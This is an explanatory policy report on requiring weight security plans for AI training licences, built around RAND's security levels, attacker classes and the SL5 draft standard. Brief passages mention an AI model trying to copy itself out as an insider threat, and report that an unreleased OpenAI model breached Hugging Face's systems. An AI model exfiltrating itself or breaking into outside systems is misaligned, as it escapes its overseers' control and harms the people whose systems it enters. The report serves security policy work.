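# Model weight security plans as a condition of approval for frontier AI training

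## What is protected, and why a licence would depend on it

Model weight security means protecting a trained AI model from unauthorised copying. At present, each developer largely decides for itself how well to protect its models. Some proposals for governing advanced AI would instead require a developer to get a licence before a very large training run, by showing that the trained model is unlikely to be stolen. In the international version, the developer (the applicant) submits a security plan to an international body (the reviewer), which judges it.

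### What the weights are, and what a thief still needs

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Engineers lay out a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps, called the architecture, and set its weights to random values. Training then adjusts the weights over months, on many thousands of chips, until the output becomes useful. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and most of what that money buys ends up in the weights.

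The resulting file is small for what it cost. Its size is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. The largest of Meta's first LLaMA models (2023) had 65 billion weights, or 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. Developers of closed models, whose weights stay private, rarely publish their weight counts. At the same precision, a model with a trillion weights would take up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about four and a half hours.

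To run the model, the thief needs chips with enough memory to hold it. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, has 80 gigabytes, so a two-terabyte model needs 25 of them, plus a few more for working space. These would fit in four servers, which a criminal group could rent. The thief also has to know the model's architecture, including the number and order of its layers and how it converts text into numbers. The names and dimensions of the arrays in the file reveal much of this, and openly published models have similar designs, so a competent engineer could probably work out the rest. A state that wants the model for its own hackers would need far less hardware than a company serving millions of customers.

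Developers also guard algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods and know-how that improve a model or make it cheaper to train. Stealing these secrets makes it easier to build a model, though the thief would still have to train it. An employee can take some of them by memorising them.

### Who would decide, and at what threshold

Licensing proposals mostly sort training runs by size, measured in FLOP, the number of elementary calculations used in training. The measure is crude but attractive because a regulator can know it in advance, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until it exists.

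*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out the most detailed scheme. Developers would first notify their government of training runs above about 10²⁶ FLOP, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval before starting, as they would for a rocket launch or certain dangerous biological experiments. The application would contain a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, with details of the developer's information security. Belfield expects the security requirements to rise through the five levels defined by RAND, an American research institute, and thinks companies may need help from their state's intelligence services to reach the upper ones. National regulators would grant the licences, and an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check the regulators. The agency would also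 set common standards, monitor compliance and perhaps send auditors into data centres. States without a regime certified by the agency could not import advanced chips.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for binding limits on advanced AI, proposes a purely national scheme. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* calls for an independent American agency that would require a training licence for every model above 10²⁵ FLOP and a separate licence for large data centres. That training threshold is a tenth of Belfield's. He puts GPT-4, the OpenAI model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it would have needed a licence under ControlAI's rule but not under his. Applicants would present detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures to shut a model down. The agency could also set standards for cybersecurity, physical security and insider threats. The brief does not mention weights by name,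 but such standards would plainly cover them.

A more drastic design puts an international board of experts in charge of the largest runs. Above a lower threshold, inspectors from a state or an international body would monitor training as it happens and could pause it. Above a higher threshold, runs would be forbidden by default, and an exception would require a supermajority of the board and the consent of every state in the agreement. Both thresholds would rise daily on a fixed schedule and drop whenever someone found a more efficient way to train. Weight security is one item in this design's set of standards, most of which nobody has written yet.

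None of this is law. No international licence for AI training exists, and no international body has the power to grant or refuse one.

The closest thing to such a licence in force in late 2026 is American, and it concerns the release of models, not their training. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. The order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licence. Ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it did not get the go-ahead for a broad launch until July. Critics say the result amounts to licensing. The fullest statement of this criticism is Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing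 System* (Center for American Progress, 2026). Conner objects less to the power itself than to its use in secret and without a statute.

The administration finalised its framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers. So outsiders can't tell whether the government looks at weight security.

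Other arrangements are looser. Six companies signed a one-page White House accord on 29 September and promised internal controls, audits and a review by their boards. The controls listed in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) deal mainly with what a model might do, such as hacking, rather than with who might copy it. The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Tam's *United States* covers state laws in California, which already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois, which will require yearly independent audits from 2028. The European Union can ask developers for information about their security. None of these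 arrangements has a regulator approve a security plan before training begins.

### The case for the condition

A licence would also require the developer to test the model before release, monitor its users and switch it off if it turned out to be dangerous. These conditions bind only the developer, so they would not cover a stolen copy. Bengio and colleagues point out that whoever steals a model can strip out its safeguards and, unlike the developer, has no reputation, customers or legal department to worry about. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, adds that the thief could redistribute the unrestricted version at scale. Justin Cappos, a security researcher at New York University, makes the same point about models whose weights are public in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. He says a company can put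 safeguards around a model that runs on its own machines, but they become meaningless once the user holds the weights.

Some precautions are built into the weights and remain after a theft. If a developer removes dangerous material from the training data, for example, a stolen copy of the model will not have learned it. Bengio and colleagues report that such filtering can resist harmful retraining ten times better than defences added afterwards, though it may weaken some useful abilities. They also report that a determined attacker can disable safeguards by retraining on harmful examples, and that nobody can yet reliably measure how well any of these defences would hold. A reviewer could therefore give some credit for a model that would be less dangerous if stolen, but it would be unwise to give much.

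A theft also can't be undone. The evidence for this comes from models that developers released on purpose. Hosting sites can take down a file, which stops casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it keeps it, and the developer can't correct copies it doesn't control. A state that stole weights might well keep them to itself, so the damage could be narrower than that of a public release, but it would be no more reversible.

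Time limits the damage from a theft. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. If that gap persists, much of what a thief gains will be free to download a year later. This weakens the case for guarding ordinary models at great expense. It weakens the case less for a model with a dangerous ability, where a year's head start may be what matters and where one hopes nobody will publish an equivalent.

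The condition would attach to training and not, as in the American framework, to release, because protection has to be in place before there is anything to steal. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, and the later ones are nearly as valuable as the final version. Belfield gives the possibility of theft as one reason governments use compute thresholds, since someone might steal a model before governments could see what it can do. Security also takes time to build. Bengio and colleagues judge that a coordinated effort could make some improvements fairly quickly, but that securing the hardware supply chain and the buildings would probably take years. A reviewer who found a weakness in the supply chain or buildings at the end of training could do little except order the developer to delete the model or accept the risk of theft.

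This argument establishes when the condition should apply, but not how strict it should be.

### Would developers not protect their weights anyway?

A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has a strong incentive to keep competitors from getting it for free. One could argue that the company would protect the model anyway, and that a licence condition only adds paperwork.

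Self-interest leads a developer to spend too little on security because a theft would also harm others. Suppose, using invented figures, that a theft would cost the developer 1 billion dollars and everyone else 50 billion. A measure that lowers the chance of theft by one percentage point is then worth 10 million dollars to the developer and 510 million to society. If the measure costs 100 million, a sensible company would decline it, although the public would want the company to pay. In general, if *p* is the chance of theft, *L* the developer's loss and *D* the loss to others, the developer weighs the cost of security against its own expected loss, *pL*, while the expected loss to society is *p*(*L* + *D*).

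Nobody knows how large *D* is, but there are reasons to think that it can exceed *L*. *AI Security Priorities* describes both a danger to the developer's business and a national loss, potentially of years of technological advantage. A foreign intelligence service that uses a stolen model in secret may not take any customers from the developer. Bengio and colleagues observe more generally that AI developers bear only part of the potential harm from the risks they create. They add that companies lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments have, a problem that money doesn't solve.

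This reply shows that companies will probably spend too little on security, but not that a licence is the best remedy. Liability for the damage, or public money for defences, would also reduce the shortfall. However, liability works poorly where the harm is irreversible and could exceed everything the company owns, which is the case that worries advocates of licensing.

### Leaks and thefts so far

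Two leaks are well known. In March 2023 somebody posted a download link for Meta's LLaMA weights on the forum 4chan, about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. In both cases the files seem to have come from people who had received them with permission, so neither contradicts the finding of Bengio and colleagues that, as of December 2025, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented.

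A breach confirmed a year later qualifies this finding. In November 2026 Fireworks AI, which runs models for business customers, confirmed that intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of customer accounts (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) describes the models as incomplete model weights. Fireworks attributed the breach to a criminal group. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports a second intrusion in the same month as the first, through an outside cloud provider. The models belonged to customers and did not include the flagship of a leading laboratory.

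No theft of model weights from a leading laboratory seems to have been publicly confirmed by early December 2026. Alper notes in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report, that few thefts of weights are known. The report covers letters from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asking five American companies for data on every known attempted theft. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published five headline findings in November, none of which mentions stolen weights. One concerns capabilities that Chinese developers extracted from American models, which usually means training on those models' answers (distillation). The other four concern the spread, price, state backing and risks of Chinese open-weight models. The committee's report also has a classified annex.

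The public record is weak evidence either way, because victims may not detect a breach or may choose not to disclose it. In its first notice, in October, Fireworks reported no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. It took the company about a month, with help from outside investigators, to discover that there had been such access. Those intruders were criminals after money, and a state service trying to stay hidden might be harder to detect.

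## Security levels and what each one claims

A clean record proves little, so a reviewer needs another standard. The five security levels in Belfield's licensing scheme, SL1 to SL5, come from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. For each level, RAND names the strongest class of attacker that a system should stop and lists the minimum measures it thinks such a system needs.

RAND aimed to create a shared vocabulary. General cybersecurity frameworks had moved from fixed levels to letting each organisation choose its own requirements. This works well enough when only the organisation stands to lose. But RAND (2024) points out that organisations can disagree widely about what it takes to stop the same attacker, which matters more when a theft would harm others.

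The scale covers only the secrecy of the weights, not sabotage of a model, misuse by ordinary users, or algorithmic secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposes five separate levels for algorithmic secrets.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts, more than half of whom had worked for the kind of company that a reviewer would be judging. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and four more had worked at such organisations earlier. The other fourteen were six government specialists in information security, six experts from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. RAND would have struggled without the AI company experts' knowledge, but their involvement means that likely applicants helped to shape the standard.

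With the experts' help, RAND sorted attack operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each class covers operations up to roughly the capability described for it below.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional security skills | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No attack infrastructure, no access to the target |
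| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person with broad security skills | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access. Insiders have far fewer resources but significant access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications |
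| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | As OC4, with infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The classes describe operations rather than countries. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. The same intelligence service might therefore attack one developer at OC4 and another at OC5, depending on how badly it wants each model, and neither a developer nor its reviewer would know which class of operation to expect.

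The budgets can also be misleading because they cover a single operation, and a state that has already built its tools can reuse them at little cost. RAND therefore warns against judging a system safe just because an attack on it would be expensive to develop from scratch.

The label on each class is only an example, and the description takes precedence. This matters if AI does more of the hacking. A criminal gang whose software did the work of a hundred specialists would count as close to OC4, and a system built to stop the criminal gangs of 2024 might not stop it.

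### From 38 attacks to five levels

RAND next compiled 38 ways to steal weights, which it calls attack vectors. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them somewhere. RAND also included some that most of the commenting experts considered new but likely, and a few advanced ones that several experts vouched for without public proof.

The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each attack. Scores run from 1 (a chance of up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent), in steps of 20 percentage points. RAND showed the experts tentative scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could debate in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes the final scores as a "center of mass" of opinion and not as true averages.

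These scores largely determine the level at which a measure is introduced. Defences against an attack start at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for it. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so defences against it start at SL3. An armed break-in scores 1 up to OC3 and 2 for OC4, so defences against it start at SL4. Applying this rule to all 38 scores gives the following count of attacks that each level must address for the first time.

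| Category of attack | Total | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 4 | – | – | – | – |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | – | – | 3 | 1 | – |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 2 | – | 1 | – | – |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks | 3 | – | – | 2 | 1 | – |
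| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 1 | – | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | – | 2 | 1 | – | – |
| Human intelligence | 5 | – | – | 3 | 2 | – |
| **All categories** | **38** | **10** | **5** | **14** | **8** | **1** |

Hardly any of SL5 follows from this rule, so it depends more on judgement than the lowest levels do. The one attack that becomes feasible only at OC5 is a military takeover of the site, and the armed guards that RAND adds at SL5 would not stop an army. OC5 differs from OC4 mainly in that the same attacks work more often, and 24 of the 38 have a higher score for OC5. RAND had no formula for turning these higher scores into extra measures. It considered how measures interact and how many backups a system needs in case some fail, and settled the lists through repeated discussion with the experts.

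A reviewer could easily read too much into the scores. They assume an attack on an average technology company with roughly SL1 security, so they don't estimate how often an SL3 or SL4 system would fail. An attack also counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several harder steps remain.

An attack with a score of 1 can still succeed. If ten criminal groups each try an attack with a 10 percent chance of success, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. RAND notes this effect of repeated attempts, but under its rule the attack still counts as out of reach for that class of attacker.

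### What the levels promise and require

RAND defines an SL1 system as one that "can likely thwart" amateur attempts. An SL2 system can likely thwart most professional opportunistic attacks that are untargeted or take only moderate effort. An SL3 system can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats, and an SL4 system can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. The wording for SL5 is weaker because it describes only what someone could claim about the system, which "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the top institutions. RAND doesn't quantify "likely", "most" or "plausibly".

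Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. SL1 and SL2 consist mainly of standard good practice, such as multifactor login, prompt software updates, encrypted storage and, from SL2, a penetration test by an accredited outside firm. The SL2 threat model excludes insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

SL3 adds defences against insiders. The developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and even authorised staff can use them only through software that makes copying difficult. RAND would let no more than 20 people make full copies, and would have several people, including a senior executive, approve each one. Any change to sensitive code needs two approvals. An elite outside team receives the system's design, its code and an employee's login, and tries to break in. The security team has at least two dozen people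 or 5 percent of the company's headcount, whichever is larger.

At SL4 the developer no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. It keeps the weights on physically separate systems and uses hardware to limit how much data can leave them. RAND suggests a yearly limit of, say, 5 percent of the size of the weights. For a two-terabyte model, that would be 100 gigabytes a year, so copying the whole file would take 20 years. But a thief may not need the whole file, because a heavily compressed copy can still perform well and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. RAND advises assuming that the effective size is at most a tenth of the actual size. The theft would then take two years, by which time the model may be out of date.

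An SL4 developer would also use confidential computing once it is available, so that a chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that other software on the machine cannot read. Its security team would grow to about 100 people, at least ten of them with first-hand experience with state-level attackers, and could veto product decisions. RAND suspects a standard cloud service could not provide the required isolation.

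Under SL5, training and most research take place on a completely isolated network. Nobody may work with the system alone, and the developer writes its own software or gets it from an exceptionally reliable source. For models that serve customers, RAND proposes tamper-proof devices that could run a model but, because of their hardware, could never release its weights. It knew of no such device. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

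RAND wrote these lists with five settings in mind: training, research, use inside the company, service to the public, and installation on a customer's premises. A level therefore applies to one system in one setting, not to a whole company. A developer could train a model at SL4 and later serve it to the public at SL2. If a licence said only "SL4", the reviewer and the applicant could sign it with different systems or settings in mind.

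### Why completing the list does not prove the outcome

A security level can refer to an outcome or a benchmark, and the two are easy to confuse. "SL4" can mean that the system would stop most OC4 operations, or that the developer has put RAND's SL4 measures in place. A reviewer cares about the outcome but can check the benchmark much more easily.

RAND writes that its benchmarks "represent neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and that they should inform security teams' decisions rather than replace them. It also says that judging which real systems meet the requirements is challenging and even controversial.

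One reason is that the attacks are different ways to steal the same file, and a thief needs only one to work. Strong defenses against hacking do not make up for weak defenses against bribery. If a developer completes 49 of 50 measures but fails to remove a poorly protected backup copy, it is 98 percent compliant, yet a thief can still steal the weights from that copy.

Many of the measures are also matters of degree. RAND asks for an "elite" outside team, "significant investment" in advanced security systems and a security team with "unreasonable" power to resist pressure from the rest of the company. Two applicants could honestly claim to meet these requirements and have very different security. Tighter definitions would help, but RAND worries that an overly prescriptive framework would lead an organisation to focus on the checklist instead of its own weaknesses.

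Even a perfect implementation would cover only the attacks that the experts knew about and could discuss. RAND assumes that states have methods unknown to security experts, and gives examples of techniques that state attackers developed years or decades before anyone else discovered them. Seven of the 38 scores, including those for all five AI-specific attacks, also carry a warning that the attack could change very rapidly. A benchmark from 2024 may therefore become less useful even as it becomes easier to meet.

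Some of RAND's details do little harm in a document written to inform security teams, but they would cause trouble if a regulator copied them into a licence, because an applicant's lawyers would quickly find the slips. At SL5, RAND allows up to 50 gigabytes to leave the isolated network each month, including anything people carry out. That is 600 gigabytes a year, which for a two-terabyte model is six times the suggested SL4 limit on network traffic. The two rules are compatible because the SL4 limit still applies to the network and several people must approve each transfer. On its own, though, the 50-gigabyte figure would make SL5 looser than SL4 for any model smaller than 12 terabytes. RAND also asks for an enclosure that meets "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, but this American standard for cryptographic hardware has only four levels.

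RAND accepts that a developer may achieve the same protection by somewhat different means, so a missing measure does not prove that a system is insecure either. It recommends the benchmark for spotting organisations that consistently fall short of what experts expect. This suggests that the benchmark gives a reviewer better grounds for refusing a licence than for granting one. An applicant that lacks many SL4 measures and has no good substitutes is probably not secure against OC4 operations, but one that has them all may still be insecure.

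### Disagreement grows with the level

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3, where some wanted slightly more and others slightly less. They disagreed much more deeply about SL4 and SL5. At one extreme, some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker. At the other, some claimed no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation.

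The case for SL5 depends on the view that top-priority operations can be stopped, but only at great expense. If SL3 is already enough, SL5's additional measures are a waste of money. They are also a waste of money against an OC5 attacker if nothing can seriously hinder one, though they may still help against weaker attackers. RAND's lists reflect a compromise between these two positions, but RAND doesn't report how many experts held the middle view.

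Experts also disagreed about particular measures. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Some considered limits on outgoing data extremely useful and nearly painless, while others said they would not work and would severely disrupt legitimate use. Even experts who agreed on which measures to include often disagreed about which contributed most to security. This would complicate a reviewer's decision when an applicant proposes to substitute one measure for another.

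Similarly, the experts' estimates behind the lists varied little for ordinary digital attacks but a lot for attacks involving physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. The experts also agreed more about attackers up to OC3 than about states.

A likely reason is that the evidence is secret. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Few people who have seen such operations are free to describe them, so interviewing another 32 experts would probably not settle the matter. An international reviewer would find it even harder, because the governments with the best evidence about OC5 operations are the ones that carry them out.

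The experts overwhelmingly agreed on the need for modern, well-implemented security foundations, which let a security team see and control what happens on its systems. They also overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the most promising next step, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. A reviewer could press applicants on both points without deciding who is right about SL5.

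### Independent layers and shared flaws

RAND's main answer to unknown methods of attack is to require several independent layers of security, meaning layers that the security team believes would each hold even if all the others had failed completely. SL3 requires two, SL4 four and SL5 eight. The numbers rise because an OC3 attacker will occasionally have a secret software flaw to exploit, an OC4 attacker will have many, and an OC5 attacker can keep finding new ones. Testers examine each layer separately, and if one fails, RAND counts the whole system as failing.

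This approach is attractive because several independent layers are much less likely to fail together than any one is to fail alone. If, for illustration, each of four layers fails 10 percent of the time and the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail together is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000.

Now suppose that the four layers also share a flaw, such as dependence on the same supplier's chip or the same administrator, and that an attacker can exploit it 1 percent of the time to defeat all of them at once. If *c* is the chance that the shared flaw defeats every layer, *p* the chance that a layer fails independently and *n* the number of layers, the chance of total failure is *c* + (1 − *c*)*pⁿ*. For four layers this is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about one in 100, which is roughly a hundred times the chance without the shared flaw.

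| Layers | Total failure if independent | Total failure with a 1 percent shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Two (SL3) | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 50 |
| Four (SL4) | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| Eight (SL5) | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 100 |

With these invented figures, going from four layers to eight brings almost no benefit, so the developer would do better to look for the shared flaw. The real risk is higher than the formula gives, because a competent attacker would look for whatever the layers have in common rather than strike at random.

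So a reviewer learns rather little from the number of layers in an application. Testing each layer separately isn't enough either, since four layers can each pass and still depend on the same administrator. A reviewer would learn more by asking the applicant which suppliers, software, staff and keys the layers share, and what would happen if each of these failed. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies this thinking to the links between sites by requiring two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers. Using different suppliers makes a shared flaw less likely, but they may still buy parts from the same factory or use the same open-source code. Nobody can measure the remaining risk precisely, so a reviewer should be suspicious of a claim that it is one in 100 million.

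### Turning the benchmarks into standards

In a separate study, RAND examined how sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care enforce security standards. It identified four elements of a working compliance regime: leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, verification, and enforcement. The security levels give a regulator a rough version of the requirements but none of the other three elements.

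In their draft, Thiergart and Tzfati try to make the requirements for SL5 precise. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. In *Security*, a talk given that May, Thiergart (2025) said the group had around 40 people. By the time of the draft, its technical side alone had 100, including security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

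Version 0.1 of the SL5 standard appeared in March 2026. It builds on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the American standards agency NIST, and adds guidance to existing controls where SL5 requires something different. The web edition, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), was updated on 4 June and contains 43 controls in ten families. These controls cover only preparations that take years, such as secure buildings, hardware and staff vetting. Most controls in existing high-security standards would also apply, but the standard leaves the mapping to them for later versions.

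The draft by Thiergart and colleagues has a broader aim than RAND's benchmark. It seeks to protect research, software and the data going in and out of a model, as well as its weights, and it considers sabotage as well as theft. It also counts an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, though version 0.1 contains no measures specific to that threat. It describes SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart top-priority operations", leaving out RAND's qualifiers "be claimed to" and "most". This makes the claim slightly stronger than RAND's, although the draft's list of measures is still incomplete.

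The drafters are unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content hidden in training data and other outside material, and whether encryption can protect long-distance links against attacks by states. If encryption can't, developers would have to move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted drives, which could rule out training one model at several sites.

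The current draft suits a developer that has already decided to protect itself. The developer chooses which of its models need SL5 and sets many of the detailed requirements. Its own chief security officer or site security manager approves the secure buildings. An international reviewer would have to take over at least some of these decisions. Otherwise, it would be licensing each applicant against a standard that the applicant had partly set.

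The American government has started with the computing equipment. In July 2026 NIST published a first draft of SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), written jointly with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The public could comment until 25 September. The draft compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and identifies new threats and possible solutions. It is meant to prepare for guidelines, so even the final version would not set requirements that an applicant could pass or fail.

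It also covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling systems, the supply chain and staff to related work. Physical access, supply chains and human intelligence account for 15 of the 38 attacks on RAND's list and are among the subjects its experts disagreed on most. A framework for the whole data centre was still in development when the draft came out.

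## What the plan must promise: the required level and the date

A promise to reach SL4 is too vague on its own for a reviewer to judge. The security plan would also have to specify which systems the level covers, which attackers the defences should stop and when the defences will be ready.

### What a plan would contain

Nobody has yet written a plan for an international training licence. Judging by the SL5 draft and security plans in other fields, it would need roughly these parts.

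| Part | What the applicant would state |
|---|---|
| Assets | The models it will protect, including backups and the copies saved during training, and any algorithmic secrets the licence covers |
| Attackers | The class of operation the defences should stop, and whether it includes employees or the model itself |
| Sites and hosts | Every building that will hold the weights, who owns it and which networks reach it |
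| Access | Who may use the weights, who may copy them and how many people must agree |
| Staff | How deeply it vets each role, and how it monitors people afterwards |
| Suppliers | Who makes the chips, network equipment and software, and how it checks them |
| Testing | Who attacks the system, how often, and what counts as failure |
| Incident response | Who may cut the connections, whom the applicant tells and how soon |
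| Schedule | Which measures exist now, and a date for each of the others |

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues shows how specific such entries can get. It places the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of the network that are the only places where anyone may use them, and each enclave must fit inside a single building. Staff fall into five tiers of vetting, and only the top tier may enter the protected areas without an escort. The entries also depend on one another. For example, how much of the American building standard for rooms holding secret intelligence applies depends on whether the developer wants to prevent only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage and the theft of algorithmic secrets. A reviewer would therefore have to settle which assets need protection, and from which attackers, before it could assess the building requirements.

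Developers' public descriptions are much vaguer. In October 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a list of 17 kinds of security control that it planned to adopt. They include granting only temporary access to the weights, with a colleague's approval, planting fake weights as bait for intruders, and sweeping for listening devices. Anthropic called the list non-binding and kept it general to avoid helping attackers. That is sensible in a public document, but an applicant would have to specify how often it conducts the sweeps and in which buildings.

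The plan could follow the format used by FedRAMP, the American government's programme for approving cloud services. In FedRAMP's traditional process, the provider writes a system security plan that defines the boundary of the service and explains, for each applicable control in NIST's catalogue, who carries it out, how, and whether it is already in place or only planned. At the strictest level, more than 400 controls apply. A separate document lists known weaknesses and a date for fixing each. Since the SL5 draft builds on the same catalogue, applicants could reuse some of this paperwork.

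The format doesn't specify which attackers a provider must be able to stop. FedRAMP's level depends on how much harm a breach would do, and that level determines the list of controls. A provider can complete the list without showing that the controls would stop any particular attacker.

In the United States, a nuclear operator's security plans must show that the plant could withstand a given kind of attack. They cover barriers, guards and their training, the response to an assault, and computer security, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves them as part of the licence. A reviewer of AI training would want both a description of the attack the defences must withstand, to judge whether they are enough, and a list of controls, to check whether they exist.

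### Who defines the attacker

In nuclear regulation, the design basis threat is the attack that an operator must be ready for. It describes the outsiders and insiders who might try to steal nuclear material or sabotage the plant, including their weapons and skills. The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends that the state define it, using its own intelligence. The United States publishes only an outline and gives operators the details. An operator can argue that its defenses are adequate but cannot dispute the description of the attackers.

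AI developers mostly decide for themselves which attackers their security must stop, and they can revise that decision. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Eight days later the company activated the standard for a new model. A developer that can change which attackers its standard covers can always meet that standard, though this change may have been an honest account of what the defences could do.

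If the reviewer defined the attacker, every applicant would face the same one. RAND's classes would be a natural start, and the reviewer could require, for example, that the system stop an OC4 operation. The reviewer would then have to specify what the class leaves open, such as how many employees might be helping, whether they can include the cloud host's staff, and whether the attackers have an AI model as good as the one they are trying to steal. The reviewer may also need to count the model itself as a possible attacker. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026. A plan therefore can't assume that every threat is outside the network.

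The nuclear comparison fails for attacks by foreign governments, which are the attackers that matter most for weight security. American rules don't require a nuclear operator to design its plant against attack by an enemy government, since defending against that is the state's job. The host state could take over some of the work of protecting weights, such as stopping an armed assault or catching a foreign intelligence service that recruits staff, but the plan would then depend partly on promises that the applicant can't make.

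An international reviewer would also be describing what its own members' intelligence services can do, presumably with their advice. RAND's classes at least don't name anyone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests another way to avoid this problem. It recommends basing security on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible, industry-wide safety regime, and says that those inside it need not count as threats to each other's weights. If every leading cyber power joined the licensing system, the required level could be much lower.

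That would be rash, because a state that joins can still gain from a stolen model, and a secret theft would be hard to trace to it. The discount makes sense only if membership also lets inspectors see which models a state is running, and few states would let them inspect their intelligence services.

### Three ways to choose the level

The reviewer still has to decide which level to require. It could require the same level for every licensed run, raise the level as tests show what the model can do, or set it before training based on a forecast of those capabilities.

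The differences are clearest when a model turns out to be more capable than expected. In an invented example, a developer expects its next model to be a somewhat better coding assistant, for which the reviewer would accept SL3. Eight months into training, tests show that the model can do the work of a whole research team, for which the reviewer would want SL4. The developer needs 18 months to reach SL4.

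| Rule | Level at the start | After the surprise |
|---|---|---|
| SL4 for every run | SL4 | The weights already have the right protection |
| SL3 for every run | SL3 | The weights need more, but the licence doesn't ask for it |
| Level follows measured capability | SL3 | The licence demands SL4 at once, and the developer needs 18 months |
| Level follows the forecast | SL3 | The licence still asks only for SL3 |

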